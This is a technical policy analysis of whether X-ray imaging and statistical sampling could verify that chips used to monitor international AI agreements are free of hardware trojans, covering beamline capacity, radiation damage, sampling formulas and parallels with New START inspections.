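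### When the software draws the expected circuit

The obvious objection to all methods that rely on prior knowledge is that they may draw the normal circuit where the trojan is. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe how this happens. They split an object *θ* into two parts:

*θ* = *θ*(measured) + *θ*(null)

The measurements reliably determine only some of the information in an image of the chip. The rest leaves no trace in the data, or a trace too weak to distinguish from noise. Any reconstruction has to fill in that missing information using assumptions, and more of it is missing when the scan uses fewer angles or photons.

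This has already happened in medical imaging. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, reports that many of the best-scoring programs in a reconstruction contest produced false features. Some made abnormal structures look normal. The quality scores didn't reveal these errors. One of the scores was structural similarity, which is closely related to a measure Kang and colleagues used.

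The best reply is to keep the learned image out of the decision:

1. A program calculates from the design file the diffraction patterns that the die should produce in the actual beam.
2. It compares them with the raw measurements and flags each tile where the difference is larger than photon noise and normal manufacturing variation can explain.
3. The instrument scans the flagged tiles again, from all angles and with a full exposure.
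4. Inspectors reconstruct those tiles without a learned model and compare them with the design.

This works well for added metal. Extra copper shifts the phase of every ray that passes through it, so it leaves a trace at every angle, even if a network would have removed it from the image. Rescanning adds little time as long as few tiles need it. A factory could try to overwhelm the inspectors with harmless deviations, but having that many would make the chip suspicious.

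Comparing the raw data with the design works less well for metal that has only moved. Suppose someone shifts a connection up by 40 nm, which might join it to a different wire. In views within 17 degrees of vertical, as in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, its image moves sideways by at most 12 nm. At 20 nm resolution, this would barely change the raw data, so the comparison would not help much. At the Swiss tilt of 61 degrees, the image moves by 35 nm at every angle of rotation, well over the resolution. Laminography with few angles is therefore safer for detecting such shifts than a narrow range of near-vertical views.

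The comparison also needs an accurate model of the experiment. The beam wobbles, the stage is never exactly where its sensors place it, and wires vary in width, so the program has to estimate all of these from the same data. If it can adjust the estimates too freely, it can fit a trojan as a slightly wider wire, but restricting it too tightly makes unaltered chips fail. A blind test would measure how often each error happens. One team would have chips made with alterations of known sizes and mix them with unaltered ones, and another would scan them without knowing which were which. The studies above compared their images with fuller images or altered a design file, so they don't show how small a trojan such a scan would find or how often it would flag an unaltered chip.

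## Whether every chip could be imaged

A beamline can image chips only while its ring supplies X-rays to experiments, which is a little over half the year. The Advanced Photon Source's *APS Operational Statistics* gives 5,000 hours a year as the typical schedule, excluding time for accelerator studies. The facility's reliability summary reports that the ring delivered 4,809 of its 5,000 scheduled hours, or 96%, in fiscal year 2025, so 5,000 hours is a reasonable estimate, though slightly high.

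### Dies per beamline per year

The table divides 5,000 hours by the imaging times worked out earlier for the reference die. The last column gives the number of beamlines needed to image a million dies in one year.

| Time per die | Basis | Dies per beamline per year | Beamlines for a million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | Ideal flux, 20 nm | 3,000 | 330 |
| 30 hours | Published forecast, 250 nm | 170 | 6,000 |
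| 2 days | 2024 rate with a 10,000-fold gain, 20 nm | 100 | 9,600 |
| 20 days | 2019 fine scan with a 10,000-fold gain, 20 nm | 10 | 96,000 |
| 95 days | Present-day detector, 20 nm | 2 | 460,000 |

The longer scans would do worse than this in practice, because a ring shuts down between runs. The 5,000 hours in 2025 were split into three runs of 1,544 to 1,887 hours. A 95-day scan takes 2,280 hours, which is longer than any of these runs, so the die would have to stay on the stage through a shutdown or be removed and remounted. Three 20-day scans fit into each run, which makes nine dies a year.

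Within those runs the beam failed 127 times, or once every 38 hours on average, and the longest stretch without a fault was 209 hours. A 20-day scan would therefore have been interrupted about 13 times, and none could have finished uninterrupted. After each fault the optics cool down and warm up again, and the operators have to check that the beam still hits the same spot on the die. Faults may become less frequent as the new ring matures. The facility aims for 70 hours between faults, and its funder, the US Department of Energy, requires 50.

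Changing and aligning dies takes up a larger share of beamline time when scans are short. If it takes 20 minutes per die, a beamline that scans each die in 100 minutes images 2,500 dies a year instead of 3,000. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and an optimistic one without a robot.

### How many chips an agreement might need

No agreement of this kind exists yet, so the number of verification chips has to be assumed. A current AI accelerator draws roughly 1 kW, or about 2 kW with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a 1-gigawatt data centre holds about 500,000 accelerators. This section assumes an agreement that covers the equivalent of 20 such data centres, or 10 million accelerators. The true number changes quickly and depends on which chips the parties count, but the conclusions below would hold even if this estimate were off by a factor of three.

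The guarantee processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sits beside a single accelerator, so 10 million accelerators would need 10 million of them. Using one chip for each server of eight accelerators would reduce this to 1.25 million, though each chip would have to monitor more traffic and would probably be larger. The number of network taps like those of Baker and colleagues is harder to estimate. In many clusters each accelerator has its own network port, and tapping every port would again take 10 million chips. If inspectors monitored only the links that leave a data centre, 200 sites with 100 links each would need 20,000 chips.

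The next table is based on assumed die areas of 25 mm² for every standalone chip and 800 mm² for an accelerator with the verification circuit built in. A 25 mm² die takes a quarter as long to image as the reference die. A beamline-year is one beamline working for the full 5,000 hours.

| Design | Chips | Beamline-years in the ideal case | Beamline-years at 20 days per reference die |
|---|---|---|---|
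| Built into each accelerator | 10 million | 27,000 | 7.7 million |
| One per accelerator | 10 million | 830 | 240,000 |
| One per server | 1.25 million | 100 | 30,000 |
| One per external link | 20,000 | 1.7 | 480 |

These totals are for imaging the whole stock once. If operators replace their accelerators every five years, a fifth of the stock will be new each year and need imaging, for as long as the agreement lasts. The work doubles if each side insists on scanning every chip itself.

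A handful of beamlines could image all the chips only in the last row, and only in the ideal case. States also need trusted chips least in that case, because Cankaya and colleagues' device monitors traffic in and out of a data centre without a processor that both sides trust. The designs that extend inside the data centre have by far the most chips to check.

### Beamlines, rings and who would pay

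When Levi and Aeppli wrote in 2022, the Swiss Light Source was one of the 15 brightest sources of coherent X-rays built. Most beamlines on such a ring are not used for ptychography. The beamlines that could do ptychography with X-rays hard enough to penetrate a die include cSAXS, ID16A in Grenoble, I13-1 at Diamond, HXN at Brookhaven, NanoMAX and CoSAXS at MAX IV, and PtychoProbe at the Advanced Photon Source. If each of 15 rings had two suitable beamlines, there would be 30, a guess that is probably right to within a factor of two.

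If all 30 did nothing else, they could image 90,000 reference dies a year in the ideal case, 300 at 20 days each, and about 65 with a present-day detector. But most synchrotrons are public facilities where scientists apply for time, a panel ranks the applications, and the successful applicants typically get a few days. The Swiss team's fine scan of 2019 stopped at a disc 40 µm wide only because the team had two days for the measurement, according to its article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a trade magazine. A state could not get thousands of scans through this process.

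It could pay for its own beamlines. Menzel's estimate of 4 million francs for redesigning cSAXS, an existing beamline, excludes staff. A new beamline would also need an undulator, a shielded enclosure and a crew, so 15 million dollars is a reasonable assumption for the total. Building it could take about three years, since cSAXS was still being commissioned nearly three years after the old Swiss ring shut down.

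Space for beamlines on existing rings would run out before the money to build them. The Advanced Photon Source's *For Prospective Users* page from 2009 lists more than 40 beamlines at one of the largest rings in the world. The 330 beamlines needed for a million reference dies a year would fill eight rings of that size. Galayda's *Status of the Advanced Photon Source* gives the cost of building the original ring as 468 million dollars, roughly a billion at today's prices. Eight rings and 330 beamlines would cost about 13 billion dollars, and planning and building a new ring could easily take most of a decade.

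The rings would be expensive for a physics project but not for the AI industry, and spread over 20 years their price comes to 650 dollars per die before running costs. Computing is the bigger obstacle. At the 1.5 to 2.5 million dollars per reference die estimated earlier, reconstructing a million dies would cost 1.5 to 2.5 trillion dollars, more than a hundred times as much as the rings. Small chips would cost a quarter of that, which is still far too expensive. Checking every chip at 20 nm therefore only makes sense if inspectors can compare the diffraction patterns with the design file and reconstruct just the few tiles that don't match, which nobody has shown to work on a real trojan.

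The Swiss team has long hoped that industry would pay for beamlines. Robinson (2017), in *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*, quotes Gabriel Aeppli of the Paul Scherrer Institute as saying that, if the method works, "chip makers will not hesitate to invest in dedicated beamlines". He pointed to pharmaceutical companies, which already had their own. Their stations for protein crystals are highly automated and use robots to swap samples, and a chip beamline would need such a robot too.

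Drug companies and chip makers don't need to image whole dies by the million, as inspectors would. A drug company measures many small crystals for a short time each, and a chip maker would mostly want to look at small regions of a few chips to find out why they failed or whether a new process works. A rival state would also have little reason to trust scans from a beamline owned by the company under suspicion. Industry money could still pay for faster stages and detectors, which inspectors would then get more cheaply.

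### Getting the die ready

The die has to come out of its package before it can be imaged. This is routine for a single chip from a shop, as the Swiss team found with a 50-dollar Intel processor. But a guarantee processor is supposed to share a tamper-proof enclosure with its accelerator. Opening the enclosure defeats its purpose, and resealing it would mean redoing the part of the assembly that the other side most wants to watch. Inspectors would do better to image bare dies before packaging and then follow them to the assembly line.

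According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, the only preparation the 16 nm chip needed for laminography at 6.2 keV was polishing the plain silicon on its back down to 20 µm. The beam passes through this silicon at a slant, so it crosses about 41 µm of it, and roughly a quarter of the photons get through. Tomography can't be used on a chip meant for deployment, because it requires cutting a pillar out of the die.

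A die 10 mm wide and 30 µm thick, including the circuit, bends and breaks easily. It needs a support that lets X-rays through and does not soften in the beam. Makers of stacked memory routinely handle silicon nearly as thin, so they could probably handle such dies in volume, but they would bond each die to a carrier or another chip afterwards. At 15 keV, the laboratory could leave most of the silicon in place and avoid handling such a thin die, but the exposure would be longer.

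Once the die is on the stage, the operators have to find the axis of rotation, bring the circuit layer to the right distance from the optics and record the beam. Laser interferometers then track the die's position relative to the part that shapes the beam. The Swiss team wrote in the same magazine that these measurements continuously steer the stage, with a precision better than the intended resolution. Brighter X-rays don't shorten any of these steps. If preparation and alignment took a technician half a day per die, a million dies would take about 2,000 person-years.

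### What the X-rays do to the circuit

Robots and more rings could in principle solve the problems described so far, but they cannot reduce the radiation dose that an image needs. The dose is the number of photons that cross each square metre, times the energy of one photon, times the share that a kilogram of material absorbs. Du and colleagues use the same relation, with a further term for photons that the material in front has already stopped.

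The thinned reference die needs 1 × 10^17 photons at 10 keV. At the Swiss tilt this is 2.1 × 10^21 photons per square metre of beam. Each carries 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, and silicon absorbs 3.4 m² worth of beam per kilogram, so the dose is

2.1 × 10^21 × 1.6 × 10^-15 × 3.4 = 1.1 × 10^7 Gy.

The dose would be a quarter of that, about 3 × 10^6 Gy, on the less cautious reading of the photon formula. Either way, scanning faster does not reduce the dose, because the same number of photons reach the chip in less time.

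Du and colleagues assume that a specimen can tolerate 10^9 Gy, about a hundred times the dose of the 20 nm scan. They base this on experiments in which doses of that order changed the size of particles in lithium-sulphur batteries and weakened the diffraction from crystalline silicon on an insulator. The ceiling tells an experimenter when the structure starts to change under the beam and spoil the picture. It has nothing to do with whether the chip still computes. (At 4 nm the dose would be 625 times higher, about 7 × 10^9 Gy, and would break even this limit. Levi and Aeppli already list deformation from too much exposure among the things their algorithms should learn to correct.)

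A transistor fails at a much lower X-ray dose than its crystal does. X-rays knock electrons loose in the thin insulating layers around the transistor, and the positive charge left behind stays trapped there. This charge shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches, or lets current leak through it when it should be off. The dose a chip can tolerate varies greatly with its type.

The most delicate chips are those with flash memory or similar storage. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* advise a limit of 0.15 Gy when X-raying two of the company's programmable chip families. Above that dose, the risk of programming failure or data loss grows. A 20 nm scan gives more than ten million times that dose.

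Plain logic tolerates far more radiation. Physicists have tested it to very high doses because they put chips next to the collision points of particle accelerators. *Radiation Tolerance of 65nm CMOS Transistors* (2015) cites tests by Bonacini and colleagues, who found only minor changes in 65 nm transistors after 2 × 10^6 Gy, except that narrow transistors of one polarity, called PMOS, lost a good part of their current. The 2015 experiment went up to 10^7 Gy, and the PMOS transistors recovered some of their current during and after annealing, which lets trapped charge escape. *TID Degradation Mechanisms in 16-nm Bulk FinFETs Irradiated to Ultrahigh Doses* (2021), by Ma, Bonaldo and colleagues, reports significant degradation in 16 nm transistors at doses up to 10^7 Gy, with more leakage and a weaker response to the gate.

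| Dose | Scan or test |
|---|---|
| 0.15 Gy | Microchip's limit for two families of programmable chips |
| 450 Gy | Calculated, 250 nm scan |
| 1.8 × 10^4 Gy | Calculated, 100 nm scan |
| 2 × 10^6 Gy | 65 nm transistors: narrow PMOS types lose current |
| 3 × 10^6 to 1.1 × 10^7 Gy | Calculated, 20 nm scan |
| 10^7 Gy | 16 nm transistors: significant degradation |
| 10^9 Gy | Ceiling of Du and colleagues |

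So a 20 nm scan would give a chip roughly the dose at which ordinary logic begins to fail, though the damage might be a little less than this suggests. Ma and colleagues gave their doses for silicon dioxide, which absorbs a little over half as much per kilogram as silicon at 10 keV, although electrons from nearby copper make up some of the difference. They also found the worst damage in transistors with a strong electric field on the gate during irradiation, and a chip in a scanner would be powered off.

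I think the reasons for pessimism are stronger, or at least apply to more chips, than those who call the method non-destructive believe. Real scans use more photons than the formula requires. By the earlier estimate, the 2019 fine scan used 27 times as many. *In situ ptychographic nanotomography captures activation, mobility, and deactivation of supported catalysts* reports a dose of about 10^8 Gy for a recent scan of a catalyst at 35 nm. That is ten times the dose calculated for a chip at a finer resolution, though the material was different and the experiment perhaps did less to limit the dose. A chip also fails when its weakest part does. In *Analysis of TID Failure Modes in SRAM-Based FPGA*, Paccagnella, Gerardin and Bagatin (2014) exposed a programmable chip to a synchrotron beam 20 µm wide to find its most vulnerable circuit.

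### A chip that can be checked or used, but not both

If the scan ruins the chip, imaging every chip leaves none to deploy. Inspectors would have to image a random sample instead, however fast the beamline is. The images would be evidence about the deployed chips only if the imaged and deployed chips came from the same masks and the same production run, and if the factory could not tell beforehand which chips the inspectors would take.

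If X-ray imaging ruined the chips, it would also lose much of its advantage over electron microscopy. A second party could still repeat the measurement on the scanned die, but an inspector who did not plan to use the chip again might prefer electron microscopes, because a laboratory can buy and install dozens of them.

A chip that the scan damages but leaves working may be worse than one that clearly no longer works, because it could pass its tests after the scan and fail a year later in a data centre. The operator would blame the X-rays, the other side would suspect sabotage, and nobody could easily prove either explanation. Before deploying scanned chips, the parties to an agreement would have to scan a batch, run it under heavy load for months, and agree on what failure rate to expect.

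### The best case for checking every chip

Checking every chip looks much more feasible if the parties design the chip to be scanned. They could choose an older manufacturing process, in which the finest wires are farther apart. In the 65 nm generation, the tightest pitch is roughly 200 nm, so a resolution of 100 nm is just enough to resolve all the wiring. A scan at 100 nm takes 125 times fewer frames and 625 times fewer photons than a 20 nm scan of the same area.

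The saving is smaller if the chip has to do the same job. With wires five times as wide, the same circuit covers 25 times the area. Imaging it takes a fifth as many frames and a twenty-fifth as many photons, but a 25 mm² processor would grow to 625 mm², too large for the Swiss stage. A guarantee processor that double-checks the arithmetic of a modern accelerator is therefore a poor candidate. A simple chip that holds a signing key, counts operations and enforces a licence might well fit into 25 mm² of an old process, leaving the heavier work to chips that need less trust.

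Recording such a chip with a present-day detector would take about 4.6 hours. With the pauses between some 400 angles and the time to change the die, a total of six hours seems realistic. The stage would have to sweep at about 4 cm per second, some 80 times faster than in the fastest test at Diamond, and the beam would have to be coherent over a spot nearly 30 µm wide. The flux already measured in Grenoble would be enough. One beamline could then image about 800 chips a year.

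At that rate, imaging 20,000 chips on external links would take five dedicated beamlines five years. Building the beamlines would cost about 75 million dollars at the assumed price, and computing would add 3,000 to 5,000 dollars per chip, or 60 to 100 million dollars in total. States that care about an agreement on AI could afford this. Imaging a million such chips would take 120 beamlines ten years, and those beamlines would fill three large rings. Imaging 10 million in the same time would take ten times as many beamlines.

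The dose is tolerable too. At 100 nm it is about 1.8 × 10^4 Gy, and even 27 times that is only about 5 × 10^5 Gy. *X-ray analog pixel array detector for single synchrotron bunch time-resolved imaging* (2010) describes a detector chip whose radiation-hardened half still worked after 6 × 10^5 Gy, with a manageable rise in leakage. Designers can also make a chip more tolerant by using more area. *A review of advances in pixel detectors for experiments with high rate* (2017) explains that in 65 nm chips for high doses, they replace the standard logic cells with less dense ones. Flash memory would have to go on a separate chip or be left out, so the key might be stored in fuses that the parties blow after the scan.

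A coarser scan of a modern chip, at 250 nm, would deliver only about 450 Gy, which much modern logic should survive, but it would miss the fine wiring where a small trojan would be. The old process helps because the smallest thing worth hiding in such a chip is larger, though the transistors would still be too small to see at 100 nm.

The parties would also need to know that the chip in the server is the one that was scanned. Levi and Aeppli compare the small irregularities in their images to fingerprints, so a scan could also be used to identify the die later. But checking the die this way would mean taking it back to the synchrotron and exposing it to another dose of X-rays. The parties would more likely seal each die into its package right after the scan, in front of inspectors from both sides.

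## What imaging a random sample can show

Suppose an agreement relies on 10,000 verification chips. Inspectors image 294 randomly chosen chips, and every image matches the design. If 100 chips had carried a trojan, the inspectors would have had a 95% chance of imaging at least one of those 100. If only one chip had carried it, the chance would have been 3%. The usefulness of a sample therefore depends mostly on how many altered chips a cheater needs.

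### The chance of finding an altered chip

Let *N* be the number of chips, *d* the number of altered ones and *n* the number in the sample. The first chip drawn is unaltered with probability (*N* − *d*)/*N*. If it is, *N* − *d* − 1 of the remaining *N* − 1 chips are unaltered, which gives the probability for the second, and so on. Multiplying the *n* fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is unaltered. The detection probability is what remains:

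detection probability = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* chips from *a*. This is the hypergeometric formula, and we assume for now that a scan never misses an alteration.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they check a store of sealed containers. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approximates the exact formula. The approximation looks at the altered items instead of the sample. Each altered chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so all *d* stay out with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *β*, the risk of missing them all that the inspectors will accept, and solving for *n* gives

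*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*)).

For 100 altered chips in 10,000 and a *β* of 5%, the approximation gives 296 samples and the exact formula gives 294, so using the approximation means imaging two more chips than necessary.

| Altered chips in 10,000 | Samples for 95% detection | If each scan finds 80% of alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 294 | About 370 |
| 10 | About 2,590 | About 3,240 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible: at most 80% |

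The size of the stock hardly affects how many chips must be sampled if the share of altered chips stays the same. With 1% altered, a 95% chance of detection takes 299 samples from a stock of 10 million, five more than from a stock of 10,000. Dividing 3 by the altered share gives the approximate sample size at this detection level. But if the cheater needs only ten altered chips however large the stock is, the sample has to grow with the stock, and a stock of 10 million would require 2.6 million samples.

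According to *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, a clean sample limits, with a stated confidence, how many defective items the lot can contain. A clean sample of 294 therefore does not mean that the stock is 95% certain to be clean. What the inspectors should believe also depends on what they suspected beforehand. If they thought it equally likely that the stock held 100 altered chips or none, a clean sample of 294 lowers their suspicion from 50% to 5%. If they thought ten altered chips or none equally likely, it falls only to 43%.

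### Scans that miss an alteration

The sensitivity of a scan is the chance that it reveals the alteration in an altered chip. With a sensitivity *s* and a share *p* of altered chips in a large stock, each draw finds an alteration with probability *sp*, and the sample needs

*n* = ln *β* / ln(1 − *sp*)

chips. With 1% of chips altered and a sensitivity of 80%, that is 373 instead of 299.

Photon noise limits sensitivity to the smallest alterations. A piece of copper with an expected SNR of exactly 8, the stricter threshold discussed earlier, falls below that threshold half the time, because noise is as likely to weaken the signal as to strengthen it. Reaching 80% sensitivity takes an expected SNR of about 8.8, or 22% more photons, and reaching 98% takes about 58% more. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 98% shrinks the sample from 373 chips to 305, so the total number of photons stays nearly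 the same. When the detector limits the imaging speed, though, extra photons add no time, so inspectors should expose each die for longer and image fewer dies.

These calculations assume that misses happen by chance, independently in each scan, but some misses repeat in every chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied electron microscope images, taken from the back, of chips from four manufacturing generations. Designers assemble circuits from a library of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical function. In every library, the team found pairs of cells that look the same or almost the same but have different functions. Often, one inverts a signal that the other passes on. The team also showed in a design that swapping only a few cells for their lookalikes could add a backdoor to a small processor. They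 did not manufacture it, but most of the cells involved already appeared in the image collection.

If the method cannot detect 20% of possible alterations, imaging a thousand more chips still leaves the detection probability at 80%. A 3D X-ray image also captures the wires within each cell, so it might distinguish some pairs of cells that look alike from the back. The study did not test this, and it did not cover changes to the doping, the trace impurities that control how a transistor behaves. A 20 nm X-ray image probably wouldn't show those changes either.

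Dorschel and colleagues recommend identifying pairs of cells that look alike in advance and keeping those pairs out of the designs of sensitive chips. They expect this to add little area and slow the chip only slightly. Both sides have to accept a verification chip's design anyway, so this seems an easy rule to agree on.

### False alarms and second scans

A sample of several hundred chips will almost certainly produce some false alarms. At a threshold of 8, photon noise alone would look like an extra piece of copper about seven times in 373 small verification chips. These alarms are quick to clear, because noise does not recur in the same place and rescanning a suspicious tile takes about half a percent of the time needed to scan a whole 25 mm² die.

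Real manufacturing flaws are harder to rule out, because they also appear in the second scan. If 1% of unaltered chips contain a flaw that looks suspicious, a sample of 373 has a 98% chance of including at least one, so the parties need to agree beforehand what to do when inspectors find one. Inspectors could compare the spot with the same spot on other dies, check whether any extra metal connects anything, and cut the area open under an electron microscope. They lose little by cutting, because the X-rays have probably already made the chip unfit for use.

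The second scan should be a longer exposure of the flagged tile, rather than a repeat of the first scan. If a chip counts as altered only when two equally good scans both flag it, an 80% sensitivity falls to 64%, and the sample has to grow from 373 chips to 467. The longer exposure avoids most of this loss.

Arms control offers a model for setting the false-alarm rate in advance. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could use a neutron detector to confirm the owner's claim that an object on a missile or bomber was not a nuclear weapon. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets the limit for the object's reading at the background count plus four times the square root of that count. Both the background and the object's reading are averages of two measurements, so chance alone would push a non-nuclear object over the limit only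 about once in 30,000 tests. An agreement on chips would need an equally explicit rule, based on blind tests of chips with known alterations.

### A change in the masks

Chip factories print each layer of a circuit by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. If someone alters a mask, every die made with it has the same alteration in the same place. Inspectors then need to image only one die's worth of area, however many chips the factory makes.

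That area can come from several dies. Ten beamlines could each image a different tenth of the design, each on a different die. A 25 mm² chip that takes a present-day detector about 24 days would then take about two and a half days. Each side could use its own beamlines and dies, and repeat any part of the other's work. If a scan finds only 80% of alterations, imaging a second die's worth of area raises the chance of detecting a given alteration to 96%, provided the misses are independent.

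Small chips complicate sampling because a mask usually carries several copies of a small design side by side, and an attacker could alter only one of them. The largest field that a standard lithography machine exposes at once, 26 mm by 33 mm, has room for 30 square dies of 25 mm². Inspectors would have to record where in the field each die came from and image one die from each position. At 12 hours each, 30 dies would take 15 days on one beamline.

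### A change in one batch

A factory could also use unaltered masks for most of its production and an altered one for a single batch, called a lot. A lot is usually 25 wafers, the silicon discs on which dies are made. A wafer 300 mm across holds roughly 2,600 dies of 25 mm², so 10 million chips come from about 154 lots.

If inspectors drew chips at random from the whole stock, they would need about 460 for a 95% chance of including one from the altered lot. Taking one chip from each of the 154 lots guarantees one. If imaging detects the alteration in 80% of the altered chips it checks, imaging two chips from each lot, or 308 in total, gives a 96% chance of finding it. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, an international plant-health standard, makes the same distinction, with separate calculations for pests that gather in one part of a shipment.

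The calculation depends on how a batch is defined. If only a tenth of the dies in the altered lot carry the change, inspectors need 36 dies from each lot, or more than 5,500 in total. They should therefore define a batch as the smallest group of dies that the factory could have treated differently, and sample from each one. That group may be a single wafer, and 10 million chips come from about 3,800 wafers.

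### A few substituted chips

The hardest attack to catch by sampling takes place after manufacture. Someone could make ten altered chips elsewhere and swap them for genuine ones, perhaps in a warehouse. If there were 10 million chips in all, a random sample of realistic size would be very unlikely to include any of the ten.

Inspectors then need a check they can run on every chip. It can be much cruder than a full image, because it only has to show whether a chip is the same as the ones already imaged. For example, they could measure how long signals take to cross the circuit or how much power the chip draws during a standard test, or they could take infrared pictures through the back of the die. Dorschel and colleagues note that infrared leaves the chip intact but shows less detail. They think electrical tests may catch some trojans that images miss, though they expect the stealthiest ones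 to be very difficult to catch.

Suppose a cheap check flags 90% of altered chips and, by mistake, 1% of good ones. Out of 10 million chips that include ten substitutes, it would flag about 100,000, including nine of the substitutes. Instead of investigating every flagged chip, the parties can scrap them all, losing 1% of production, and send a random few to a beamline. If the check's errors are independent, a cheater who needs all ten substitutes to get through has almost no chance, but one who needs only a single chip still has a good chance, because the check could miss any of the ten.

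### Beamline time

The next table converts these samples into beamline-years of 5,000 hours, for a stock of 10 million chips of 25 mm² each. It assumes 80% sensitivity and at least 95% detection. The 6-hour column is for a simple chip made in a 65 nm process and imaged at 100 nm. The other columns are for a modern chip imaged at 20 nm. The 12-hour and 5-day columns assume that the rates of the 2024 and 2019 Swiss scans, respectively, rise 10,000-fold, and the 24-day column assumes a present-day detector.

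| Alteration | Dies to image | 6 hours each | 12 hours each | 5 days each | 24 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the masks, same in every die | 2 | 12 hours | 1 day | 10 days | 48 days |
| In one lot of 154 | 308 | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | 7 years | 35 years |
| In 1% of chips | 373 | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 9 years | 43 years |
| In 0.1% of chips | 3,743 | 4.5 years | 9 years | 90 years | 430 years |
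| In ten chips | 3.2 million | 3,900 years | 7,800 years | 78,000 years | 370,000 years |

Existing detectors are fast enough to check for altered masks, provided the stage and the beam can keep up with them. If each die took 5 days, a state with five dedicated beamlines could check every lot of a modern chip in under two years. Detecting a substitution of ten chips by random sampling is infeasible, even at the speed in the fastest column.

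Reconstruction adds to the cost. At the earlier price of about $400,000 to $600,000 for a small die at 20 nm, reconstructing two dies would cost around $1 million, and reconstructing 373 would cost $140 million to $230 million. For the simple 65 nm chip, reconstructing 373 dies would cost less than $2 million.

### When a sample is evidence about the other chips

The formulas assume that every chip was equally likely to be selected and that the unselected chips have not changed since. A factory that wanted to cheat would try to make those assumptions false before it tried to hide something from the X-rays.

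**The party that distrusts the chips has to control the draw, and the draw has to happen after manufacture.** A factory that knows in advance which chips will go to the beamline can make just those chips honestly. The draw should also be random, because inspectors who pick by hand fall into habits. If both sides fear manipulation, they can exchange secret numbers in sealed envelopes and use the sum to select the chips, so that neither side can steer the result alone.

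**The inventory has to be complete**, because chips missing from the list can't enter the sample. Inspectors would have to reconcile the number of wafers entering the factory with the number of good, faulty and scrapped dies coming out. New START handled a similar problem by having each side mark every missile and heavy bomber with a permanent unique identifier, give the other side the list, and let inspectors read the marks on site, according to its *Annex on Inspection Activities*.

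**Custody has to be unbroken until the chips are in service.** It is convenient to guard the chips as whole wafers, because nobody can swap a single die on an uncut wafer and 3,800 wafers are far easier to guard than 10 million loose chips. The 20,000 chips for external links would fit on eight wafers. Both sides could watch the cutting, draw the random sample on the spot, and seal the remaining dies for packaging.

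**Images of a random sample are evidence about the other chips only if something links the two groups.** Wafer records and seals provide part of that link, and a cheap test of every finished chip provides the rest. Without it, even perfect images of 373 chips are evidence only about those chips, which nobody will ever use.

### How arms control inspectors choose their equipment

New START also let inspectors choose among equipment the other side supplied. If both countries agreed to use the inspected side's neutron detectors, that side brought one to three sets to the point of entry. The inspecting side could examine a sample of each model beforehand for up to 30 days. It could also partly dismantle the delivered sets and seal their cases. The sets then stayed in a secure room that neither side could enter alone. On arrival, the inspectors picked one or more sets and had up to four hours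 to test them.

The *Annex on Inspection Activities* gives inspectors the right to choose and doesn't require a random draw, but the effect is similar, because a host who tampered with one of three sets could not be sure that the inspectors would use it. When the inspecting side supplied the detectors instead, the host could take them apart and ask questions about them, so each country could examine equipment it had not built.

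Sandia Lab News, the newsletter of the American laboratory that built a later version of the detectors, reports that the Russians inspected the new equipment for 30 days before approving it. It also reports that the team made fewer than 24 sets, which is few enough for experts to examine each one by hand.

Another difference is that New START inspectors used the detector they picked, whereas chip inspectors would scrap the chips they picked and rely on the ones they left behind. Custody of the unpicked items therefore matters more for chips than it did for detectors. Joint storage is the part of the New START procedure that carries over best: the items stay in one side's building under the other side's seals, and can be accessed only when both sides are present.

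### Sampling in proposals for AI agreements

Several of the 2025 proposals mention random samples, usually briefly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips match the agreed design. Baker and colleagues list grinding down a random sample, scanning it and analysing its circuits as one way to authenticate hardware. They say overseeing manufacturing could replace or supplement this, and they class both methods as technically ambitious.

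They worry most about delay, since finding a trojan after a year may be too late. They suggest scanning several samples of the same layer at once, which also helps remove noise, and using many electron beams on each layer. They cite mask-writing machines, which use 260,000 beams each, as evidence that many beams can work in parallel. They also suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. That would also save much beam time, but it assumes the rest of the chip can't interfere with the module.

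The 2026 papers by Ilhan and colleagues and by Cankaya and colleagues, described at the start, rely less on any single inspection. The parties to an agreement can choose a sensible sample size only after deciding how many bad chips the agreement can tolerate, which depends on what the chips do.

### If one bad chip is enough

Sampling offers little protection if a cheater needs to alter only one chip. If all verification chips share a signing key, one trojan that leaks the key lets its author forge statements from every chip. If 100 links leave a data centre, one compromised tap may be enough to smuggle out a trained model. In either case, a sample that would almost certainly include at least one of a thousand altered chips could still miss a single one.

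One reply is that the risk of detection can deter cheating. The official aim of nuclear safeguards, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". New START relied on a similar idea and allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports that an American negotiator testified that these inspections would help deter cheating, because each side would know that the other could uncover discrepancies.

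The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. If a state gains *G* from undetected cheating and loses *L* if caught, it expects to lose by cheating once *L*/*G* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the detection probability. A sample of 294 from 10,000 chips gives a 26% chance of catching at least one of ten altered chips, so the penalty has to be about three times the gain. If only one chip is altered, the chance falls to 3% and the penalty has to be 33 times the gain. It is hard to imagine a penalty that large for a state that expects cheating to give it a decisive lead in AI.

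Deterrence also requires knowing whom to blame. An extra missile on a base belongs to the country that owns the base, but a trojan might come from the designer, the factory, a subcontractor or a foreign intelligence service. The accused state could also claim that the inspectors planted it. Good custody records would narrow the list of suspects, but probably not to one.

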